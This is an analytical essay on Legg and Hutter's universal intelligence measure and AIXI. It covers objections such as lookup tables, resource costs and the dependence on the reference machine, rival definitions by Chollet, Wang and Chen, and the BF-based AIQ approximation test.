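The range of environments has to be broad because success in a narrow range is weak evidence of intelligence. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. More generally, Alexander proves that for any agent in any one environment without randomness, a second agent can earn exactly the same reward by ignoring its observations and repeating the first agent's actions in order. The reward in any one such environment therefore can't distinguish an agent that learns from one that follows a fixed sequence of actions.

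Legg and Hutter use only computable environments. They would have liked to use every possible environment, but some have no finite description, so no tester could run them. The computable ones include games of chance, because a program can specify the probabilities of a coin toss without predicting the result. Critics object that the universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no known physical law, including those of quantum theory, is uncomputable in the relevant sense. Even if one were found, they expect an agent good at computable environments to cope with most situations.

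Most of these environments will never exist outside the definition. Alexander defends their inclusion with the example of a world chess champion on the sinking *Titanic*. The champion will almost certainly never play again, but the skill still seems relevant to their intelligence. The example works well for chess, which people do play, but it gives less reason to care about success in a random program that resembles no task anyone has faced.

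A further objection is that the "no free lunch" theorems seem to make universal intelligence impossible. Roughly, they show that no method beats any other when one averages over all possible problems with equal weight. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply because Υ weights environments unequally. The reply is correct, but if equal weights would erase the differences between agents, there must be good reasons for choosing these particular unequal weights.

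### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. An IQ test marks 58 wrong because choosing the simpler rule is considered intelligent.

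Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player says "Yes" every time, but a "Yes" to the thirteenth note gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Because the intelligent choice can fail in a particular case, they want a measure that rewards good use of Occam's razor on average. They do this by giving an environment of complexity K the weight 2^(−K).

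Complexity here means how hard an environment is to describe, not how hard it is to do well in. An environment with an elaborate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. The weight depends on complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the environment, not to solutions.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject this appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also ask why a scientist should pick one hypothesis instead of making predictions under every plausible one.

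Υ includes every computable environment and merely weights them, so the complaint about picking one hypothesis does not affect it. Simplicity is also precise in the formula, because Kolmogorov complexity gives it an exact definition once the reference machine is fixed. The lack of a foundation is the more serious problem. Dominitz and Manski cite a defence of Occam's razor from the theory of machine learning, which justifies preferring simple hypotheses as a means to reliable learning without assuming that the truth is simple. Legg and Hutter could adopt that defence, but it supports a way of learning and does not show that an agent's success in a 10-bit environment should count about a thousand times as much as success in a 20-bit one.

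Alexander objects that performance on simple environments, those with a complexity of 100 bits or less, almost completely determines an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. The figure of 100 is best read as an illustration. Each extra bit halves the weight of an environment but nearly doubles the number of environments, so complex environments as a group lose influence much more slowly than any single one does. Legg and Hutter chose how fast the weights fall, but some bias toward simple environments is unavoidable, because infinitely many weights can add up to 1 only if all the environments beyond some level of complexity share a tiny fraction of the total.

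Alexander's own proposal avoids weights by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. To count infinitely many votes, he uses a free ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of voters are large enough to win. This method has the opposite bias, because no finite group of environments can affect the result. An agent could lose in each of the million simplest environments and still win the election. Mathematicians have also proved that nobody can write down a specific free ultrafilter, so no one can carry out the count, and Alexander offers the method for proving theorems rather than for testing agents.

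### Lookup tables and computing costs

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up each reply in a table of prepared answers, yet seems to have no intelligence of its own. Legg and Hutter admit that the same objection applies to Υ, as it does to any measure based only on behaviour. Block's point is about what is logically possible, so the size of the table does not answer it. If an environment can send one of two signals each round, a table that covers 100 rounds needs more than 10³⁰ entries.

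They answer that they "simply do not care" how the agent succeeds. An agent with a very high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, and they want to measure that ability. Similarly, they care about understanding and consciousness only if these affect performance. This is a functionalist view, in which intelligence depends on what a system does, not how it does it.

The view has more force here than for the Turing test. Sanghi and Dowe's program got respectable IQ scores but could do nothing else, so other tests would reveal its limits. A table with a very high Υ would also do well on almost any other test, at least in fairly simple environments, so a critic would have to explain what it lacks. The critic could answer that the intelligence belongs to whoever worked out the entries. David Dowe has suggested requiring the machine to hold a compressed representation of its subject, which would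 exclude the table. But a tester would then have to look inside the agent, which is hard with a person or a dog.

Legg and Hutter defend Υ by saying that a high score would be meaningful whether or not one calls it intelligence. They may be right that Υ is worth knowing, but that is a different claim from saying that it measures intelligence, and it could be true even if Υ measures something else.

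The objection about computing resources is more practical. In the formal framework, the environment does not change until the agent acts, so a program that takes a year to choose each action has the same Υ as one that makes the same choices in a second. By contrast, Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, describes intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. His definition came top in Chen's survey.

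Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence should not include resource limits. If every real agent has them, mentioning them is unnecessary. If a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They would measure efficiency separately, as intelligence per unit of computing. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) applies this approach to energy, after replacing the uncomputable sum with a weighted list of tasks.

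The rat example is persuasive, and keeping the two quantities apart makes sense. But the claim that limits are superfluous is hasty. All real agents have limits, but these differ, and an agent that does equally well with fewer resources gets no higher Υ. Learning from less experience does raise Υ, since an agent that learns in fewer rounds has more reward left to earn.

Wang would still separate learning from skill. Suppose one program solves 90 of 100 puzzles today and 90 a year from now, while another improves from 40 to 60. Wang would call the first more skilled and the second more intelligent. A single total of rewards combines skill and learning, so a programmer could raise an agent's Υ by building in knowledge of many simple environments, without making the agent better at learning.

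### Putting simple agents in order

Besides the derivation, Legg and Hutter argue that Υ ranks agents as people would expect. They describe four agents and argue that Υ rises from each to the next. The first acts at random. The second, a basic learner, records the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. The third keeps the same kind of record for the last two observations, rewards and actions. The fourth uses that record to maximise the sum of the next two rewards. The basic learner is the crude program they rank above Deep Blue, but they do not say whether Deep Blue ranks above the random agent.

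Two small environments show why memory and planning help. In the alternating environment, the agent can press up or down and earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. The rewards halve each round. An agent that always alternates earns the full reward, and a random agent earns half of it on average. The basic learner cannot connect an action with the one before it and tends to repeat whichever action was just rewarded, so it should do worse than the random agent. The two-step memory agent can find the pattern.

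In the slide environment, an agent at the bottom of a slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it always slides down, which pays 16 times as much as resting would in that round. Rewards again halve each round. An agent that keeps climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as one that always rests. The planner climbs, but the two-step memory agent mostly rests because it considers only the next reward.

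These examples make the order plausible but do not prove it. Legg and Hutter say that the two-step memory agent can adapt to any pattern that the basic learner can, and so does better in general. However, it may take longer to adapt. In the Two Coins Game with biased coins, the basic learner has to fill in 9 entries, one for each guess after each result. The two-step memory agent has at least 81, and the extra ones are useless because earlier tosses do not affect later ones. The rewards shrink while it gathers evidence. Its overall lead therefore depends on how much weight the measure gives to environments where a longer memory helps.

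The order is also weak evidence for this particular formula, because many other ways of weighting environments would probably produce the same order. It supports using many environments more than it supports the factor 2^(−K). Testing humans would be more informative. Legg and Hutter think people would do well in extremely simple environments, but they wonder whether people might score lower than some learning algorithms overall, because the brain is specialised for the human senses. If a test found this, its designers would have to decide whether common judgement was wrong or Υ had failed to measure intelligence.

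### AIXI and the theory of optimal agents

The remaining argument concerns AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts by giving every computable environment the probability 2^(−K). After each observation, it rules out or lowers the probability of environments that fit badly. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all possible futures. Like Υ, AIXI is incomputable.

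AIXI has the highest possible Υ, provided that the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI's optimality as the basis of the measure. But AIXI's top score is not independent evidence for the measure. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. The probabilities that AIXI starts with are also the weights in Υ, so AIXI must score highest.

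The theorems about AIXI's performance are stronger evidence because they do not depend on Υ. Hutter proved that AIXI eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent could do so. These environments include many standard problems in machine learning, such as prediction and classification. Legg and Hutter conclude that agents with very high universal intelligence are extremely powerful and general.

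That conclusion goes slightly beyond the theorems, which are about AIXI itself. An agent could copy AIXI for a very large number of rounds and then press the same button forever. Because total rewards are limited, almost none would remain by then, so the agent's Υ could be arbitrarily close to the maximum even though it never settles into optimal behaviour. It would still be enormously capable for a very long time, so the link to AIXI gives a good reason to think that Υ tracks something powerful. But the link does not show that Υ correctly ranks agents far below the maximum, which include every person and every existing machine.

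### Judging a definition that cannot be true or false

Several of these disputes are about how to use a word. If everyone agrees about what Block's table does, no experiment can settle whether it is intelligent. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem with the word "probability". He proposed treating such definitions as explications, which replace a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for use in science. An explication can be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false.

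Chen uses Carnap's four criteria to compare definitions of intelligence. A new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, exact, fruitful (useful for stating many general laws or theorems), and as simple as the other three criteria allow. Similarity can give way to fruitfulness, as when zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which included whales, with a narrower one that was more useful. An exact measure is not always fruitful. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact test, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it.

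Υ does well on exactness, apart from the choice of reference machine, and on simplicity, since its formula fits on one line. How well it does on similarity is less clear. Υ's low score for Deep Blue matches common usage, but a high score for a lookup table would not. Chen assesses Legg and Hutter's definition together with Wang's, as versions of "environmental adaptation", and finds both too broad, because tardigrades survive freezing and some viruses infect many species. This objection does not apply to Υ, because toughness gets a tardigrade no reward in the coin game. Chen's complaint that such definitions neglect planning fails for the same reason, as the slide environment shows.

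Judged by fruitfulness, Υ has produced more theorems than laws about real agents, and Alexander doubts that many interesting theorems will follow. He proves that, under his own method, better members make a better team, where a team is an agent whose first observation determines which of two members it acts as. It is an open question whether the same holds for Υ.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed the main rival definition in 2019. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, given what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far it had to generalise. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark based on this definition, warns that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited prior knowledge or training data. If one program needed 20 examples to master a puzzle and another needed a million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent,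 even if their final scores were equal. By this definition, Block's table has enormous skill but almost no intelligence, which agrees with most people's intuition.

Chen says that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, but this is a mistake, since needing more experience lowers intelligence under Chollet's definition. Chen's other criticisms are better. Children learn many things faster than adults do, but few people would say that intelligence declines from childhood. Learning curves can also cross. One student may learn quickly up to 90 percent and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes faster, and the definition does not determine which is more efficient overall. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts such efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday concept reduces to it.

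Chollet's definition led to a benchmark that people use. Wang shares much of Chollet's view but finds the original puzzles too specific because they are entirely visual. A larger difficulty for a universal test is that the tester has to know how much an agent knew at the start, and no one knows how to compare what evolution gave a crow with what programmers gave a robot. Chollet also aims at human-like intelligence, and ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as matching the learning efficiency of humans, whereas a universal test is supposed to work without using humans as the standard.

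Chen proposes a third definition, "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". In the fable of the crow and the pitcher, the crow predicts that pebbles will raise the water and benefits by drinking it. Chen divides prediction into slow prediction, as in planning, and fast prediction, as in dodging a truck. The ability to benefit includes thinking of possible actions and judging how good each outcome would be. To test a laundry robot, a tester could ask when it expects rain and then check how wet the clothes are.

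The proposal is close to everyday usage but much less exact than Υ. Chen gives no rule for combining accurate predictions with benefits, so the definition cannot rank two agents when one does better on predictions and the other on benefits. He also says that someone who thinks of many good actions can be highly intelligent even if their predictions are poor, which is hard to reconcile with the definition. "Benefit" is open to his own objection to reward, that people and machines may value the same outcome differently. Chen concludes that current AI agents are not intelligent, partly because they cannot make slow predictions, but his examples of slow prediction are forming hypotheses and planning ahead, and current agents do both.

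Carnap found that people used "probability" for two different concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. The same may be true of "intelligence", in which case the disagreement is partly about which concept the word refers to. Υ measures how much an agent can achieve, and Chollet's definition measures how efficiently it learns. The two often go together in people, who start life with roughly similar abilities. A machine can be high in one and very low in the other, so the designers of a test that reports a single number would have to specify which of the two it measures.

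## How the choice of reference machine changes the measure

Υ has no definite value until someone chooses a reference machine, the universal computer whose programs determine how complex each environment is. Legg and Hutter describe Kolmogorov complexity as nearly independent of this choice but concede that the ranking of agents is not. Υ takes its weights from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and Sterkenburg (2026) reports in *Solomonoff induction* that researchers widely see the choice of machine as a main challenge for that theory too.

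### Why complexity changes by only a constant

Suppose the shortest program for some environment on machine A is 300 bits long. Machine B is also universal, so it can run a translator, a program that makes it imitate A. If the translator is 50 bits long, B can produce the environment by running the translator followed by A's program, 350 bits in total. B may have a shorter program of its own, but it can be shorter than A's by at most the length of a translator that makes A imitate B. The same two translators work for every environment, so the shortest programs on the two machines never differ in length by more than a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable machines.

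Fifty bits hardly matter for an object that takes a million bits to describe, but in Υ each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so 50 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a quadrillion. Much smaller differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.1 in a card game, and a second agent earns the reverse. On machine A the maze takes 3 bits and the card game 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. From these two environments the first agent gets about 0.114 and the second about 0.027. If machine B needs 6 bits for the maze and 3 for the card game, the agents swap scores, although the machines differ by only 3 bits on each environment.

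The effect of changing machines also depends on whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero. If we fix a sequence and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a string that records a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, a random program has a chance of about 2^(−1,000,000) of printing that string. But we can build a second machine that prints the string when its input is 0 and runs the ordinary machine when its input starts with 1. This machine is still universal and needs only one extra bit to run any ordinary program, but a random program on it prints the string more than half the time.

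The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on prediction. Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol of a sequence by considering every program that fits the symbols so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence only by a constant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for predictors trained with one machine's weights and tested with another's. The extra error depends on the pair of machines, not on the sequence's length, but the bound grows quickly with the length of the translator between them.

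A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can recover from bad starting assumptions. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its starting assumptions make it avoid a good action, it may never find out that the action was good. No comparable guarantee of recovery is known for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter's results show that a general one is impossible.

### A machine built around one environment

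Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how easily a reference machine can bias Υ. Choose any environment, such as chess, and build a machine that works as follows:

- The one-bit program "1" produces chess.
- A program that starts with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1 runs forever and produces nothing.
- A program that starts with eleven 0s runs whatever comes next on an ordinary machine.

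This machine is universal because the eleven 0s give access to every ordinary program. Chess has a complexity of one bit and therefore a weight of 1/2. All other environments together weigh less than 0.001, so an agent's Υ is half its chess score plus less than 0.001. Adding more 0s would make the weight of the other environments arbitrarily small. Legg and Hutter argued that Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, assuming that the rules of chess require a long program. Deep Blue would score close to the maximum on this machine, while a versatile learner that never won a game of chess would score close to zero.

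Hibbard also describes a problem that affects every reference machine, including those chosen in good faith. A finite number of environments always determines nearly all of an agent's score, so a lucky early action in one of them can give a weak agent a lead that a better agent can't make up in other environments. Hibbard concludes that the reference machine must be constrained for Υ to be unbiased.

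### An environment where the first action decides everything

Leike and Hutter took the objection much further. They use a fixed schedule of weights for future rewards, scaled so that a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1 in total. Their argument relies mainly on the fact that any legitimate weighting of the environments stays legitimate if it is scaled down to a small fraction and the rest of the weight is given to one computable environment. This works because every environment still has some weight.

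Their method counts every program that produces an environment, not just the shortest, so it can give one environment more weight than Hibbard's limit of 1/2. For example, a reference machine could run ordinary programs only when the input starts with ten 0s, and produce a favoured environment from any other input. A random input starts with ten 0s once in 1,024 times, so the favoured environment has a weight of slightly more than 0.999.

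Suppose that environment has two buttons. If the agent presses the left button first, it goes to "heaven" and receives a reward of 1 in every round forever. If it presses the right button first, it goes to "hell" and receives 0 in every round forever. This environment has a weight of 0.999, and all ordinary environments together have a weight of 0.001. Let x be the agent's score under the ordinary weighting, which is always between 0 and 1.

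| First action | From heaven or hell | From everything else | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.999 × 1 | 0.001 × x | Above 0.999 |
| Right | 0.999 × 0 | 0.001 × x | Below 0.001 |

An agent that always presses left scores above 0.999 without learning anything, while a highly capable agent that presses right first scores below 0.001. Every deterministic agent scores in one of these two ranges, and an agent that tosses a coin for its first action scores about 0.5. Ordinary ability still affects the ranking of agents with the same first action, but it changes their scores by less than 0.001.

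Changing the measure's reference machine can also bring AIXI's score close to zero, although AIXI has the highest possible Υ when it uses the same machine as the measure. If AIXI keeps its original machine, the measure's new machine can give a weight of 0.999 to a heaven-or-hell environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. AIXI cannot avoid this by learning, because it has to act before it receives any evidence about which environment it is in.

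### The dogmatic prior

This comparison could seem unfair to AIXI because the measure uses one machine and AIXI another, so Leike and Hutter also keep the measure fixed and change AIXI's machine. They use what they call a dogmatic prior, a set of starting probabilities that can be chosen to make AIXI follow almost any rule of behaviour.

For any computable policy, meaning a rule that a program could follow, such as "always press the left button", there is an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. Suppose this environment has about 99 percent of the probability and the ordinary mixture has about 1 percent. Deviating then has an expected value of at most about 0.0099, because it earns nothing in the first environment and at most 1 in the others. AIXI therefore follows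 the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

Experience does not correct this belief, because while AIXI obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations with the same probabilities. Only disobeying would reveal the difference, and disobeying has too low an expected reward for AIXI to try it. In Leike and Hutter's example, a task pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI still follows it and does worse than random guessing.

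AIXI with a badly chosen reference machine can score almost as low on Υ as any agent can, because a dogmatic prior can make it follow a terrible policy. If Υ itself uses the dogmatic weighting, which punishes every agent that deviates from a chosen policy, that policy scores within any desired distance of the maximum. The best agent under that weighting has to copy the policy for the first k rounds, and k can be large enough that later rewards hardly count. Even doing nothing can therefore be nearly the most intelligent policy. The maximum may itself be low, however, because the weighting punishes the alternatives without giving high rewards for doing nothing.

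Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, which gives all agents the same score if only the first m rounds count. The reference machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. For every environment that rewards pressing the left button, an equally weighted one then rewards pressing the right button, so no choice is better than any other.

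### How close a lookup table can come to AIXI

Leike and Hutter also prove that, for a single fixed machine, the scores of computable policies are dense among the scores of all policies, so for any policy there is a computable one with a score as close as desired. This includes AIXI, which is incomputable, so no program can match its behaviour exactly.

The proof uses the kind of agent already described, which copies AIXI for k rounds and then presses one button forever. Such an agent is computable because a finite lookup table, like Block's, can store AIXI's action after every possible history of those rounds. If the value of a reward halves each round, copying AIXI for 20 rounds brings the agent's score within a millionth of AIXI's. With two possible signals per round, a table for 20 rounds has about a million entries, which would easily fit on a phone.

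AIXI is incomputable, so no general method can fill in the table. The theorem shows only that a suitable table exists. The table's size depends on how quickly rewards lose value. If 10,000 rounds mattered, it would need far more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

### What happens to the theorems about AIXI

Part of the theoretical argument for Υ was that it is closely related to AIXI, an agent with proven powers. Leike and Hutter's results weaken this support. Hutter proved that AIXI eventually performs optimally wherever a general agent could, but the theorem applies only to classes of environments that a single agent can master. The class of all computable environments is not one of them, since no agent can be sure of surviving both a world where the left button leads to hell and a world where the right button does. Even in a simple choice between slot machines, a dogmatic prior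 can make AIXI play a poor one forever.

AIXI still learns to predict how much reward its own policy will earn, but not how much it would have earned by acting differently.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but this result is trivial because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. If two agents act without randomness and behave differently, there is a first situation in which they choose differently. For either agent, there is a computable environment that leads both to that situation, then gives that agent maximum reward forever and the other none.

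Together with the fact about mixtures, this proof implies that for any two such agents that act differently while there is still reward to earn, some machine ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. The first ranking comes from giving nearly all the weight to the environment that favours the first agent, and the second from giving it to the opposite environment. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in this branch of mathematics as proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine, a standard that no ranking of two such agents meets.

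### Simple machines and short translators

These theorems show that some reference machines produce bad measures, but not that reasonable machines produce very different ones. A teacher could ruin any exam by giving one question 99.9 percent of the marks, but that is no reason to abandon exams. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the reference machine's complexity, for example by restricting its number of internal states and symbols. They expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they say the ranking of their four simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness call the dependence on the machine perhaps the "most worrying potential problem" with Υ, but their results changed little when they made small modifications to their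 own reference machine.

This is a sensible reply, and for practical purposes probably the best one. Its weakness is that the theory does not define "simple" or "natural". Hibbard proposed using an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, so that environments with numerical regularities, like those in much of physics, would have short programs. Someone who mainly cared about language might want built-in operations on words instead. If a built-in operation shortens an environment's program by ten bits, the environment's weight rises about a thousandfold. Both languages would be reasonable, but a calculator-like agent and a chatbot could rank differently under them. Hibbard's reason for choosing arithmetic is also a belief about the world, which does not follow from Legg and Hutter's derivation.

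A more exact condition would admit only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the length of the translators for their bad machines. In the table, U is the ordinary machine, K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself, and ε is the expected reward below which AIXI abandons the dogmatic policy π.

| Bad machine | Bits needed to run U on it | Bits needed to run it on U |
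|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for m rounds | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |

A limit of 100 bits would exclude an indifference prior for 1,000 rounds, which may need 1,000 bits in one direction, but it might not exclude a dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. The heaven-or-hell machine also needs only 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and its special environment is easy to describe. A limit strict enough to exclude all such machines might also exclude many ordinary programming languages.

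Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that the condition only replaces the choice of reference machine with the choice of standard machine. A translator is short or long only relative to some machine, and a bad machine has short translators to other bad machines.

People could agree on a standard machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point" machine, which everybody would choose because they expect others to choose it too. Such an agreement is enough for the mathematical bounds in that paper, and it would also let researchers compare their Υ scores. But a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, so agreeing on one is not as harmless as agreeing on the metre, which has no effect on which of two tables is longer.

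### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to identify natural machines by how hard they are to imitate, on the assumption that unnatural machines are harder. The machine with the built-in million coin tosses can imitate the ordinary machine with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller imagined a random walk in which each universal machine reads random bits and turns into whichever machine those bits make it imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent on each machine would measure how natural that machine is. Averaging over all machines with these shares as weights would give a measure of complexity that did not depend on anyone's choice of machine.

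Müller proved that no such pattern exists. The proof uses an endless series of machines, each of which usually turns into a slightly modified copy of itself. Once the walk reaches the first machine in the series, it has at least a 28 percent chance of following the series forever and never coming back. Müller compares this to a computer virus.

The walk settles down on some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set. Müller also found a reason why no set can be uniquely natural. Renaming the outputs of all the machines in a suitable set in the same way, for example by swapping two strings, produces another set that works just as well. Müller argues from this that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because there are always several ways to encode the same objects as strings. This general claim is an interpretation, not a theorem, but any purely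 mathematical proposal would have difficulty avoiding the renaming problem. The problem does not rule out choosing a machine for other reasons, such as how well its short programs describe the physical world.

Averaging over machines with arbitrary weights does not help either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that mixtures of the predictions of all universal machines form exactly the same class as the predictions of single universal machines, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine. Young also shows that updating such a mixture on data is equivalent to switching to a machine that suits the data better. This works for prediction because there are data to learn from, but a tester choosing a machine for Υ in this way would first have to decide which environments to use as data.

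Comparing agents without weighting the environments still requires a similar choice. In the voting method that Alexander proposed, someone must choose an ultrafilter, the rule that determines which sets of environments are large enough to win.

### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Another approach is to list properties that a good machine should have. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extend Υ to include punishments, so that total rewards range from −1 to 1. Every environment then has a dual, which turns each reward into a punishment of the same size and vice versa. They call a machine symmetric if each environment is exactly as complex as its dual.

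Any reference machine can be made symmetric if the encoding of observations and rewards meets a technical condition. The symmetric machine requires each program to start with one of two keywords. One keyword runs the program normally and the other runs it with the rewards reversed, so a program and its reverse always have the same length.

A symmetric reference machine gives equal weight to each environment and its dual, which is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. If an agent that always presses the left button earns 0.4 in some environment, it earns −0.4 in the dual, and the two cancel. Alexander and Hutter prove that every agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0 on such a machine. An agent that seeks punishment as skilfully as another seeks reward gets the negative of the other's score.

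Symmetry also stops the simplest heaven-or-hell environment from favouring one button over the other. If the left button leads to 1 in that environment, it leads to −1 in the dual, so an agent that cannot tell the two apart before its first action gains nothing on balance. Alexander and Hutter show that a similar construction makes an agent's score independent of how the buttons are labelled, which is one of the properties a stability check would test for.

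Requiring symmetry excludes many bad reference machines but doesn't identify a good one, because a symmetric machine can still concentrate nearly all its weight on one environment and its dual. Alexander and Hutter describe such a case. The environment first gives the agent a reward of 0.01. The agent can then submit a computer program, for which it loses 0.51, and it receives 1 if the program eventually stops. It finishes with 0.5 if the program stops and −0.5 if the program runs forever. In the dual, every reward has the opposite sign, so the agent can tell from the first reward which of the two environments it is in. Its Υ then depends almost entirely on a single ability, telling which programs stop.

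### A family of measures

Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the reference machine could be an advantage, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. A machine on which chess-like environments have short programs would yield a measure of chess intelligence, and a different machine would yield a measure of something else. This view is coherent, but it gives up a single scale for all agents. It also conflicts with Legg and Hutter's statement that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

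The derivation of Υ doesn't specify a reference machine, so accepting all five of its premises justifies only a family of measures, one for each universal machine. Each measure adds up rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight, but which environments count as simple depends on the machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a mathematical theory of agents that learn alongside other agents, also describes its choice of machine as arbitrary. That choice doesn't affect the theorem that follows, which holds for every machine. A test that ranks agents, however, has to use one machine, or at least a limited set of them.

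Coarse comparisons may still hold when the reference machine changes. *From AGI to ASI* uses the Legg-Hutter score only as a rough continuum from general intelligence to superintelligence, without exact thresholds. A system that outperformed people in nearly every environment with a short description in several ordinary programming languages would probably score higher than people on any reference machine that researchers would seriously propose. Comparisons between agents with similar scores or different strengths are much less reliable.

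Designers therefore have to choose the machine on grounds outside the theory, such as convention, resemblance to the physical world or common judgement about agents, and their grounds affect what the scores can later show. If they tried several machines and kept the one that put familiar agents in the expected order, that order would no longer be evidence for the test, because they had used it to build the test. The same result would count for more if they had fixed the machine first for other reasons.

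## The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient test and its consistency checks

Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine for the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), their practical approximation of Υ. They picked it because it is simple and because random programs for it are easy to generate, not because it ranked agents well. The results in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* could therefore have contradicted common judgement.

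### How the test works

To test an agent, the AIQ software does the following:

1. It generates a random program, symbol by symbol, until an end marker comes up.
2. It deletes some pointless code, and discards the program if it has no instruction for reading input or none for writing output.
3. It discards the program if any round takes more than 1,000 computing steps.
4. It runs the program as an environment for a fixed number of rounds, such as 100,000. In each round the agent chooses an action, and the program returns a reward and an observation.
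5. It records the agent's average reward per round.

The software repeats this for thousands of programs and averages the results. For N programs p₁, p₂ and so on, the score of agent π is

AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

where V̂ is the reward that the agent actually collected in one run of the program.

Υ weights the result in each environment by 2^(−K), but the AIQ formula has no weights because random sampling replaces them. A generator that tosses a fair coin for each bit produces any particular 10-bit program about once in 1,024 attempts and any 20-bit program about once in a million. In a sample of 10,000 programs, the 10-bit program would appear about ten times and the 20-bit program probably not at all. Short programs thus count for more in a plain average, and adding weights would count their simplicity twice.

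Sampling also removes the need to calculate complexity. Legg and Veness point out that an earlier test required running more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. But the tester never learns how complex an environment is, because the tester knows the length of only one program that produces it, and a shorter one may exist.

### Environments written in BF

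The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols. A BF program works on a tape of cells that each hold a number. Legg and Veness added a symbol for chance events and used another to mark the end of a program.

| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move one cell to the right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it |
| `,` | Copy the next input symbol into the current cell |
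| `.` | Write the number in the current cell to the output |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the code between the brackets until the current cell is 0 |
| `%` | Put a random number in the current cell |
| `#` | End the program |

The input is the agent's latest action followed by its earlier ones. The first number the program writes is the reward and the next is the observation. In the standard version the numbers run from 0 to 4, and subtracting 1 from 0 gives 4. The software converts the first number to a reward between −100 and 100, so 0 becomes −100, 2 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 100.

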